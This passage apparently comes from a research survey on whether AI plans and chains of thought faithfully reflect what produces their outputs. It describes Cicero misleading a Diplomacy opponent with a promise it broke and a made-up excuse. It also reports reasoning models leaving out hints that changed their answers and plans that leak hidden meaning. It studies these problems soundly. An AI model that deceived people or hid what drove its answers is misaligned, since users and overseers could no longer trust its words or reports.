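Hostile plans caused a more systematic problem. People rarely tell someone they are about to attack them, so the training data contained few messages that honestly expressed a hostile intent. When Cicero planned an attack and had to message the victim, the intent was sometimes unlike anything in its training data. Bakhtin and colleagues accepted this risk because conditioning messages on the moves Cicero really planned maximised its honesty and ability to coordinate.

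The value filter then removed messages that gave an attack away. Suppose Cicero plans to attack England and the message-writing model mistakenly produces a promise to stay away. The promise improves Cicero's prospects, so the value filter would let it through. Only the intent filter could stop it, and that filter misses about a third of contradictions. Cicero could therefore send the mistakes that help it most, without any plan to lie. The design allows this, but it isn't a measured effect.

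The intents were also too simple to express much of what players say. They listed moves, so they couldn't direct the writer to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal information at a useful moment. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also set a message's tone, single out certain moves or cover third parties, but these are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to fall outside the training data. Cicero's writer works like an ordinary language model for anything the intent leaves out.

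### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed, because its planned moves may change, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject this description. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, so they don't have to show that a program has beliefs of its own. In their main example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promises to defend England if anyone invades the North Sea, and reports back to Germany once England is convinced. They argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan to betray England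 came before the promise. In another example, Cicero agrees with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon proposes to Germany that they attack England.

In one game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This is false, but it doesn't contradict Cicero's intent, which contains only moves. A program could follow its plan perfectly and still write falsehoods about things the plan doesn't cover.

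The North Sea messages are strong evidence that Cicero misled England, but they don't show how. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, so its plan could in principle have changed from hostile to friendly and back. That seems less likely than one steady plan, but the messages alone can't rule it out. The promise was also conditional, and a list of planned moves may not have covered what France would do if somebody else invaded.

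*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as deceptive under a definition based on what a system causes people to accept, regardless of what its builders intended. Under this definition, using the value filter to conceal hostile plans is part of what makes Cicero deceptive. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk to the person receiving the messages, but it doesn't measure whether the messages followed the plan.

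In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared Cicero with human players in 24 new games. They told the humans beforehand that a computer was playing. Their software translated each message into a structured list of the moves the sender had promised, and counted a promise as broken if the move was missing from the orders the sender submitted.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment (%) |
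|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 0.76 |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57 |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2 |
| Human to a human | 2,276 | 1.5 |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. But the measure is weak, because only 51% of the messages the software flagged were actual broken commitments, and it caught only 71% of the real ones. It also can't detect promises that don't name a move, such as an agreement to be allies. The rates for Cicero and for people are percentages of all messages, and in earlier human games that Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated, about half of the messages contained no move. If Cicero makes promises more or less often than people do, the rates per promise could be quite different.

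Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But in 2,276 messages between humans, they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that senders admitted to, so their suspicion of Cicero is poor evidence that it lied more often. They also knew that a computer was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players it controlled.

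Calling Cicero "largely honest" is therefore defensible if we compare its explicit promises about moves with those of human players. Park and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Mike Lewis, one of its developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Whether that is true depends on Cicero's intent when it wrote each message.

### What a log of intents could settle

An intent describes what will happen if nobody sends another message, but players nearly always send more. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, over at most 16 negotiation rounds, so its planner produced a new intent at least 18 times per round on average. A promise that matched the intent when Cicero sent it might no longer match it a minute later.

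Suppose Cicero, playing France, promises England to keep its fleet out of the English Channel, and the fleet goes there anyway. Someone who sees only the message and the orders can tell that Cicero broke the promise. With a log of the intent behind each message, they could also check whether Cicero already planned the move when it made the promise.

| Intent when Cicero sent the promise | What happened |
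|---|---|
| The fleet stays out of the Channel | The plan changed after the promise |
| The fleet enters the Channel | The writer contradicted the plan, and the filter missed it |
| The promise concerned something the intent doesn't cover | The writer made it up without guidance from the plan |

Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 intents from Cicero but used them to measure persuasion. To test for broken promises, they compared messages with final orders, so their figures don't distinguish a change of plan from a message that ignored the plan. Comparing each message with Cicero's intent at the time would separate the two. In the North Sea case, it would show whether the plan was hostile to England when Cicero promised to defend it.

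A comment on the forum post *There doesn’t need to be a deception module or a deception neuron* compares Cicero's writer to a press secretary who receives only the current plan and never hears about betrayals the planner may have considered. An inspector who reads only the log of intents is in the same position. If the planner rated an attack on England almost as highly as peace, the log would show only peace.

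An inspector could test how well a promise predicts Cicero's behavior by rerunning the planner from the moment of the promise, simulating the rest of the negotiation 100 times, and counting how often the fleet ends up in the Channel. If it did so in 70 runs, the promise would have matched Cicero's plan at the time but been a poor guide to what Cicero would do. Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be honest when made and must then be kept. Cicero is designed to meet the first condition, but its planner can abandon any promise that stops being useful.

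### Agents that write their own plans

Cicero's orders always match its last intent, because it plays whatever the planner computed most recently. In most current agents, a language model writes a plan and then acts one step at a time with the plan in its context, but nothing forces its actions to match the plan.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents' actions match their plans. They had three open models plan and carry out tasks from four standard collections, and wrote a program that matches the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. A run passes only if the agent carries out every step that the program can check, in the planned order, though it may take other actions in between.

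| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 (%) | Qwen3.6-35B (%) | Gemma-4-26B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

These agents departed from their own plans in more than half of runs on every benchmark except WebArena. Oota and colleagues attribute the better WebArena results to short plans, but those plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps in their table, no shorter than the plans for Mind2Web. The models tested are much weaker than the strongest current ones, so better models may follow their plans more closely.

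Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable with an all-or-nothing test. If an agent carries out each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, it completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. On Mind2Web, Gemma kept to 24.8% of plans with four or five steps, which implies that $q$ is about 0.73. The formula then predicts 13% for six or seven steps, close to the measured 13.4%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 36% for Gemma, but the measured figure was 4.8%. Gemma therefore seems to have lost track of longer plans on ALFWorld altogether, while on Mind2Web it missed steps at a steady rate.

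It's also hard to say whether an agent followed a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). This seriously weakens the figures, though the low agreement is due as much to the agents' loosely worded plans as to any fault in the program.

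By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' study of coding agents, which includes the model that kept following a deleted plan, two people and a program agreed with a kappa of 0.99 when sorting individual actions into phases such as "patch" and "validate". People agree more easily on what kind of action an agent took than on whether it fulfilled a sentence like "look for the mug in likely places".

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) is another attempt to measure this, with a language model as the judge. The judge extracts the plan from an agent's record, lists each departure from it, and starts again with the new plan whenever the agent replans. It found, for example, an agent that skipped the first step of its plan and one that gave its final answer without finishing the investigation it had planned. If the record contains no labelled plan, the judge may infer one from the agent's reasoning. An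 inferred plan is more likely to match the actions, because the judge has seen the actions when it infers the plan.

Replanning makes adherence easier in any system. Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce a plan's structure, including one that carries out a step, looks at the result and revises the remaining plan. On ALFWorld, it completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models. But a plan that the agent revises after every step, like Cicero's intents, will nearly always match what it does next. Another program, which writes one plan at the start and never revises it, completed the whole plan before reaching its limit on actions in 54% to 73% of tasks.

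That program works through a fixed plan, so comparing it with a free-running agent that has a plan in its context gives a rough test of whether following the plan helps. On ALFWorld, the program solved more tasks, 55.6% against 48.0% with DeepSeek and 51.5% against 15.3% with Gemma. On WebArena, it did worse with DeepSeek, 37.2% against 47.2%. Sticking to a plan seems to help when the task is predictable enough for the plan to be right, and to hurt when the agent needs to respond to what it finds.

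Oota and colleagues report much larger gains for other programs, up to 91.8% for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, but that program tries several plans and keeps the best run. Another of their programs reached 96.3% with three attempts at each task. Much of the improvement therefore comes from extra attempts.

Liu and colleagues, whose agents received a four-phase plan from the operator, score compliance with it as

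$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3},$$

where $PPC$ is the share of phases that the agent carried out, $POC$ is the share it carried out in the right order, and $PPF$ falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that skips reproduction and validation gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Oota and colleagues, the same run would simply fail. This is one reason why nobody should compare compliance figures from different studies directly.

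Liu and colleagues found that average compliance fell by 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3, left it about the same for the other models, and raised success rates for all of them. This suggests that agents sometimes depart from a plan because they lose track of it among the file contents and error messages, not because they have found a better approach.

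Sometimes, though, a model does better when it departs from the plan. Without any plan, each of the four models fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with a plan. Most of those differences disappeared when Liu and colleagues repeated the runs, but 4 to 16 per model remained. In these cases, the plan had told the model to reproduce the bug first. The model wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch, possibly because it had seen the bug during training.

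## Whether the plan states what produced the text

A text can follow its plan exactly even if the plan leaves out the real reason for what the text contains. Most experiments on this problem study the chain of thought a model writes before an answer, not a plan for a text. Some researchers damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others plant something in the question that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

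### Planted cues and damaged reasoning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the prompts for difficult tasks. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct answers' positions formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but the reasoning they wrote gave other grounds and didn't mention the cues.

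This showed that a model's reasoning can leave out an influence that someone deliberately introduced. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined how well reasoning matches answers when no such influence is introduced. They gave an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

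In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the 24% figure, and 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was, so the model was clearly relying on its reasoning in this case.

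The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the cut or the mistake could fall.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Answers changed by cutting (%) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
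| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The answers depended heavily on the reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions, almost all of which the model could already answer. In logic, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so an output can depend on the text before it without being much more accurate.

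On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues think that a more capable model can often answer without reasoning. Results on addition problems fit this explanation, since answers depended less on the reasoning for larger models and easier problems. If this still holds, stated reasoning is least informative on tasks that are easy for the model.

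Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text, which also limits these tests. Written reasoning that changes the answer may still leave out an important influence, and written reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer may still accurately describe why the model chose it.

The form of the reasoning also matters. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer much more often when the model had first split the question into subquestions than when it used an ordinary chain of thought. The blueprints of Narayan and colleagues have a similar form, but their questions plan a summary rather than solve a problem.

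### Hints that change the answer

Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested planted cues, this time on models trained to reason at length. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models use such hints more, the models still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

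Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, including versions from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each hint. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, which Young chose at random. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The faithfulness rate is

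$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Young counted a hint as acknowledged only if another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning depended on it to reach the answer and didn't just mention it. By this standard, the models acknowledged 69.7% of 10,276 influential hints, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation between models.

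Young also used a looser method, which counted any reasoning that contained words like "professor". A panel of three judge models then decided the remaining cases. The table compares the results for the five hints that added text.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, single judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
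| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint has the highest rate with keywords, because the models nearly always mentioned the professor. It has the second-lowest rate with the single judge, which concluded that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. The method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with keywords, at 98.9%, and seventh with the single judge, at 68.3%. Young didn't check either method against human labels, so it's unclear which is more accurate.

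DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. So a faithfulness rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the hints and the judge worked.

Some answers probably also switched by accident. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the first position, yet answers switched to that option in 186 of about 5,976 runs. If unrelated changes to a prompt cause switches that often, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge in up to 29% of the 650 cases in the first row. The rate in that row would then be closer to 50% than to 35.5%. The other rows would change much less, because their hints switched many more answers.

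All of Young's text hints pointed to wrong answers, and models may acknowledge helpful hints less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may also deny seeing hints that affected their answers, as reasoning models did in earlier work described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

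By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may instead be brief and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

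Zaman and Srivastava reply that such reasoning may just be incomplete. That is a reasonable defence when the reasoning leaves out minor influences, but a much weaker one when the omitted influence decided the answer, as the hint usually did in the cases Young counted.

### From answers to plans

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides solving a symbolic problem into planning, which turns the question into a specification, and execution, which derives the answer from that specification. Similarly, a planner turns the context into a plan, and a writer turns the plan into text. Planting hints in the context tests the link from context to plan, and damaging the reasoning tests the link from plan to text.

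The results on damaged reasoning probably underestimate how much a text depends on its plan. A model can most easily bypass a plan that it could have guessed from the context, and it can guess more from an easy question with one right answer than from a story's opening scene.

The hint experiments apply only when the planner gives reasons. An intent such as "refund because the item arrived damaged" can leave out part of the explanation for the planner's choice, but the plan "ask for a photograph" offers no explanation. To test such an intent, an experimenter needs to choose a feature of the text in advance, such as whether it promises a refund, because a cue could also change the text's tone, length or order.

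The test from the kettle example, which compares many runs with and without the threat, can also show how often plans mention the threat. Suppose the shop's planner chooses "refund now" in 30 of 100 runs when the customer threatens a bad review, and in 10 of 100 runs after the experimenter deletes the threat. Apart from sampling error, the threat caused at least 20 of the 30 refund plans. If only five of the 30 mention the review, then at most a quarter of the refund plans that the threat caused mention it. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing which plans the threat caused.

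### Running the plan as a program

Tests like these measure how faithful a plan happens to be. Some researchers instead change the system so that the output has to come from the plan. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the language model out of the last step. The model translates a question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter or other solver runs it:

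$$z \sim p(z \mid c), \qquad x = \text{solve}(z).$$

To work out how many cars are in a car park that held three before two more arrived, the model writes the subquestions as comments, with a line of Python under each, and the interpreter returns 5. For a story in which Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent, the model records the two relationships, and a small program of family rules returns "grandson". Neither solver receives the original question, so its answer has to come from what the model wrote.

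This often improved accuracy. The table gives results for Codex, an OpenAI model, when it produces one answer per question.

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought (%) | Program and solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Kitchen tasks for a robot (SayCan) | 86.4 | 89.3 |
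| General-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and let the model state the answer after writing its program, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. The model was much better at setting up the calculations than at doing them. StrategyQA, which asks questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop, is difficult mostly because it requires knowing facts, which a solver can't supply. Syntax errors in the logic language accounted for 29% of the StrategyQA mistakes they examined.

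The guarantee covers only the code. Lyu and colleagues didn't require the comments to match the code, and removing the comments made little difference on three of the four tasks where they tried it. Someone who can't read code would therefore be relying on the comments, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

A faithful program can also contain false claims. The model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Human raters judged the reasoning fully correct in only 66.7% of the StrategyQA cases with correct answers. Lyu and colleagues also distinguish their use of "faithful" from its use in research on summaries, where it means that a text agrees with its source. Narayan and colleagues measure that agreement when they report the share of supported sentences.

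*Logic-LM* (2023) describes the reasoning of a similar system as faithful provided that the model formulates the problem correctly. But the solver follows the program even when the program misrepresents the problem, so an inspector should treat faithfulness and correct formulation as separate questions.

Lyu and colleagues say that the translation step is still opaque. The model could guess an answer and write a program that only prints the guess, and the solver would run it just as reliably. An inspector could spot that program, but would find it much harder to notice one with the right steps and a number chosen to fit the guess.

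*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists further problems with using solvers. Small translation errors can ruin the result, the translation can lose information needed to solve the problem, and the search can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that relaxes the logical constraints to handle translation errors and questions without a unique answer.

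The larger problem is that most plans for writing can't be executed as programs. A payment program could execute the shop's refund field, but no solver can derive a tactful apology from "apologise".

### Writing from the plan alone

Another option is to keep a language model as the writer and hide the context from it. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) do this with chains of thought in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, then has to answer from the reasoning alone, so the writer becomes $p(x \mid z)$ instead of $p(x \mid c, z)$. They call the training "Markovian" because the answer depends only on the most recent state, the reasoning.

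The training reward for reasoning $z$ and correct answer $a$ is

$$R = \ln \pi(a \mid z) - \ln \pi_0(a \mid z_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, which wrote its own reasoning $z_0$. The reward is high when the new reasoning makes the correct answer more likely than the original model's reasoning did. A penalty for departing too far from the original model's way of writing discourages the model from inventing a code.

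Viteri and colleagues trained two versions of a model in the same way, except that one was given only the reasoning and the other was also given the question. They then damaged the reasoning, for instance by deleting words or swapping characters, and measured how many more points of accuracy the version without the question lost.

| Task | Sees question and reasoning (%) | Sees reasoning only (%) | Extra loss when reasoning is damaged (points) |
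|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Short arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| Average | 70.2 | 66.6 | 8.9 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU, possibly because 150 tokens of reasoning can't hold every detail of a long question and its options. Narayan and colleagues had similar worries when they decided against a writer that saw only the plan.

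The last column fits Lanham and colleagues' results. Their model hardly used its reasoning on school science questions, where hiding the question made the most difference. Adding 15 numbers requires written steps either way, so hiding the question changed nothing important. Some extra fragility is inevitable, because a model that can't see the question has only the damaged reasoning to work from.

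One experiment by Viteri and colleagues comes close to planning a text. The model reads the first 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens of notes, and predicts the next 100 tokens from the notes alone. Damaging the notes lowered the probability of the real continuation more than it did for a model that could still see the article, which shows that the notes contain information about what comes next. The researchers didn't report whether people would find the notes useful as a plan, or whether articles written this way read well.

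They describe their reasoning as sufficient for the answer but don't claim that it is fully faithful. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question, then write correct reasoning to support it. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion, the model could also argue for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. The answer would then depend completely on that argument, but the argument would omit what prompted it.

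### Passing through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction through a layer of numbers, each of which stands for a concept with a name. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such models for sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. ChatGPT suggested the concepts, 208 for film reviews and up to 476 for other datasets. A separate program scored how well each text matched each concept, and the model learned to reproduce the scores. A final layer then calculates a score for each category $i$:

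$$s_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, a_j + b_i.$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ in the text, with negative values set to zero, and $W_{ij}$ is its weight for that category. The result is a sum, so an inspector can see exactly how much each concept contributed. On four datasets, accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary model's, and slightly higher on two. Sun and colleagues also report that a text-generating version matches ordinary models and can detect toxic requests.

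The sum is transparent, but the concept numbers come from an opaque language model. One training step also makes the concept names harder to trust. ChatGPT suggested concepts separately for each category, and Sun and colleagues set a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different category. For example, if "weak plot" is a concept for negative reviews, the model learns to score it zero even when a positive review mentions a weak plot. This step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, probably in part by training the model to encode the category in the concept numbers.

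Sun and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness by asking people whether texts that strongly activated a concept matched its name, and which of two models gave better explanations. The first question is a useful check on the concept names, but the second mostly measures how convincing an explanation is, and unfaithful explanations are dangerous because they can be convincing.

### Leakage

When a concept number carries information that its name doesn't cover, researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

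$$I(\hat{C}_i ; Y) > I(C_i ; Y),$$

where $Y$ is the correct category, $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, and $\hat{C}_i$ is the number the model produces for it. As before, $I$ is mutual information. The inequality means that the model's number reveals more about the category than the concept itself does.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an artificial dataset in which the concept labels contained no information about the categories. A model that predicted the categories through these concepts should have done no better than guessing, but it was highly accurate when it could use "soft" concepts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. When the experimenters rounded the concepts to yes or no, accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing.

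Soft concepts can leak information through their exact values. For example, a model could score a concept 0.61 for one category and 0.67 for the other, and a reader would take both to mean "probably yes." Checking whether the concepts are accurate won't reveal this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance.

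Low leakage doesn't prove that a bottleneck is good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information each predicted concept carried about the label in four image classification designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, the leakiest design 0.108, and ECBM only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image without using its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information about the label. The same is true of the plan when the shop's writer reads only the message.

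A written plan can leak through its wording. Suppose the shop's planner writes "Ask for a photograph" for most customers and "Please ask for a photograph" for those who threaten a bad review, and the writer learns to offer the second group a discount. An inspector would read both plans as the same instruction. If $M$ is what a reader understands the plan to mean, the leakage is

$$I(X ; Z \mid M),$$

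the information about the text that the exact wording adds to the plan's meaning. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage in the same way, with rounded concepts in place of $M$.

Estimating this directly is difficult because someone would have to define $M$ for every plan. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure of leakage mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the program used to estimate the information. Paraphrasing is a simpler test. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the chains of thought without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. Viteri and colleagues found that reasoning from their trained Llama model helped other models answer, including the much older GPT-2. Both results suggest that most of the useful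 information was in the ordinary meaning of the words, at least in those models.

### Which parts are faithful

No design here makes the whole system faithful, so it is more useful to ask which step each plan explains.

| Design | What the last step can use | What the plan explains | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt | Plan and context | Only as much as edits to the plan show | How the model chose the plan and how far it used it |
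| Program and solver | The code | Exactly how the code produced the answer | How the model chose the code |
| Writing from the plan alone | The plan's text | Which information the writer had | How the model chose the plan and how the writer read it |
| Named concepts, rounded | Yes or no for each concept | Exactly how the concepts produced the category | How the model decided which concepts were present |

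The solver best deserves to be called faithful, because anyone can rerun the code and follow each step. A sum over rounded concepts is also faithful in its numbers, though the concept names are not always accurate. With soft concepts, the sum is still exact, but a reader who relies on the names may misunderstand what is being added. Markovian training gives a weaker guarantee, because a language model still writes the text and can interpret its reasoning in ways that nobody can see.

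None of these designs explains how the planner got from the context to the plan. Cicero does better here because its planner chooses moves by a known formula and could record the alternatives it scored. The estimates in that formula still need explaining, though.

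## Whether plans keep their ordinary meaning under training

Semantic drift may not show up in the plans. For example, the shop's planner could keep writing "ask for a photograph" for the same customers while the writer slowly came to treat the phrase as a cue to promise a refund. Someone reading only the plans would see no difference between the first month's log and the sixth's.

A plan's meaning is likely to drift when training rewards the result regardless of what the plan said. If customers give higher ratings after a refund, a model that offers one when the plan doesn't call for it gets more reward than a model that follows the plan. Models trained only on matched examples, like the blueprint models, face much less of this pressure because every example pairs a plan with a text that agrees with it.

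### A game with two messages

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows how drift happens in a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair scores 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on the message.

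One number describes each player. The instructor says "push red" for a triangle, and "push blue" for a square, with probability $\theta_I$. The executor pushes the button that the message names with probability $\theta_E$. The pair succeeds if both players use the words in the ordinary way or if both use them backwards, so the expected score is

$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

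The score reaches its maximum of 1 when both numbers are 1 or both are 0. When both are 0, the pair plays perfectly while using "push red" to mean blue.

Training moves each number in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right).$$

(Jacob and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which affects only the speed of learning.) The direction in which the executor learns therefore depends on the instructor's habits, and vice versa. If the instructor names the wrong colour more than half the time, the executor gains by taking each message to mean the opposite of what it says.

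Suppose the instructor starts at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. The executor reads "push red" correctly more often than not, but the instructor usually says "push blue" when red is the right button. Let $x = \theta_I - \frac12$ and $y = \theta_E - \frac12$, which start at −0.2 and 0.1. If we measure time so that the factor of 2 disappears, $x$ changes at rate $y$ and $y$ changes at rate $x$. The sum $x + y$ then grows like $e^t$ from its starting value of −0.1, while the difference $y - x$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$ from 0.3. Solving for the two numbers gives

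$$\theta_E(t) = \tfrac12 + 0.15e^{-t} - 0.05e^{t}, \qquad \theta_I(t) = \tfrac12 - 0.15e^{-t} - 0.05e^{t}.$$

| Time | Instructor | Executor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the players adapt to each other, and the instructor improves slightly. But the instructor started further from one half, so the executor changes faster and falls below one half at $t = \frac12 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$. From then on, each player pushes the other towards 0. The score rises the whole time, so someone who watched only the score would think training was going well.

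The instructor and executor end up with reversed meanings whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E < 1$. An executor that starts at 0.9 drifts only if the instructor starts below 0.1, so good initial training on human language largely protects against drift.

Freezing the executor prevents drift. With $\theta_E$ fixed at 0.6, the instructor learns to name the right colour every time, and "push red" keeps its meaning. But the score can't exceed 0.6, because the executor still makes mistakes. Jacob and colleagues therefore want to train both players, since an executor that learns only from human examples is limited by their quality.

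### Why a second task helps

Their remedy is to train the same executor on a second task with the opposite rule, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor. With $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ for the probabilities that the two instructors say "push red" for a triangle, the numbers change in proportion to

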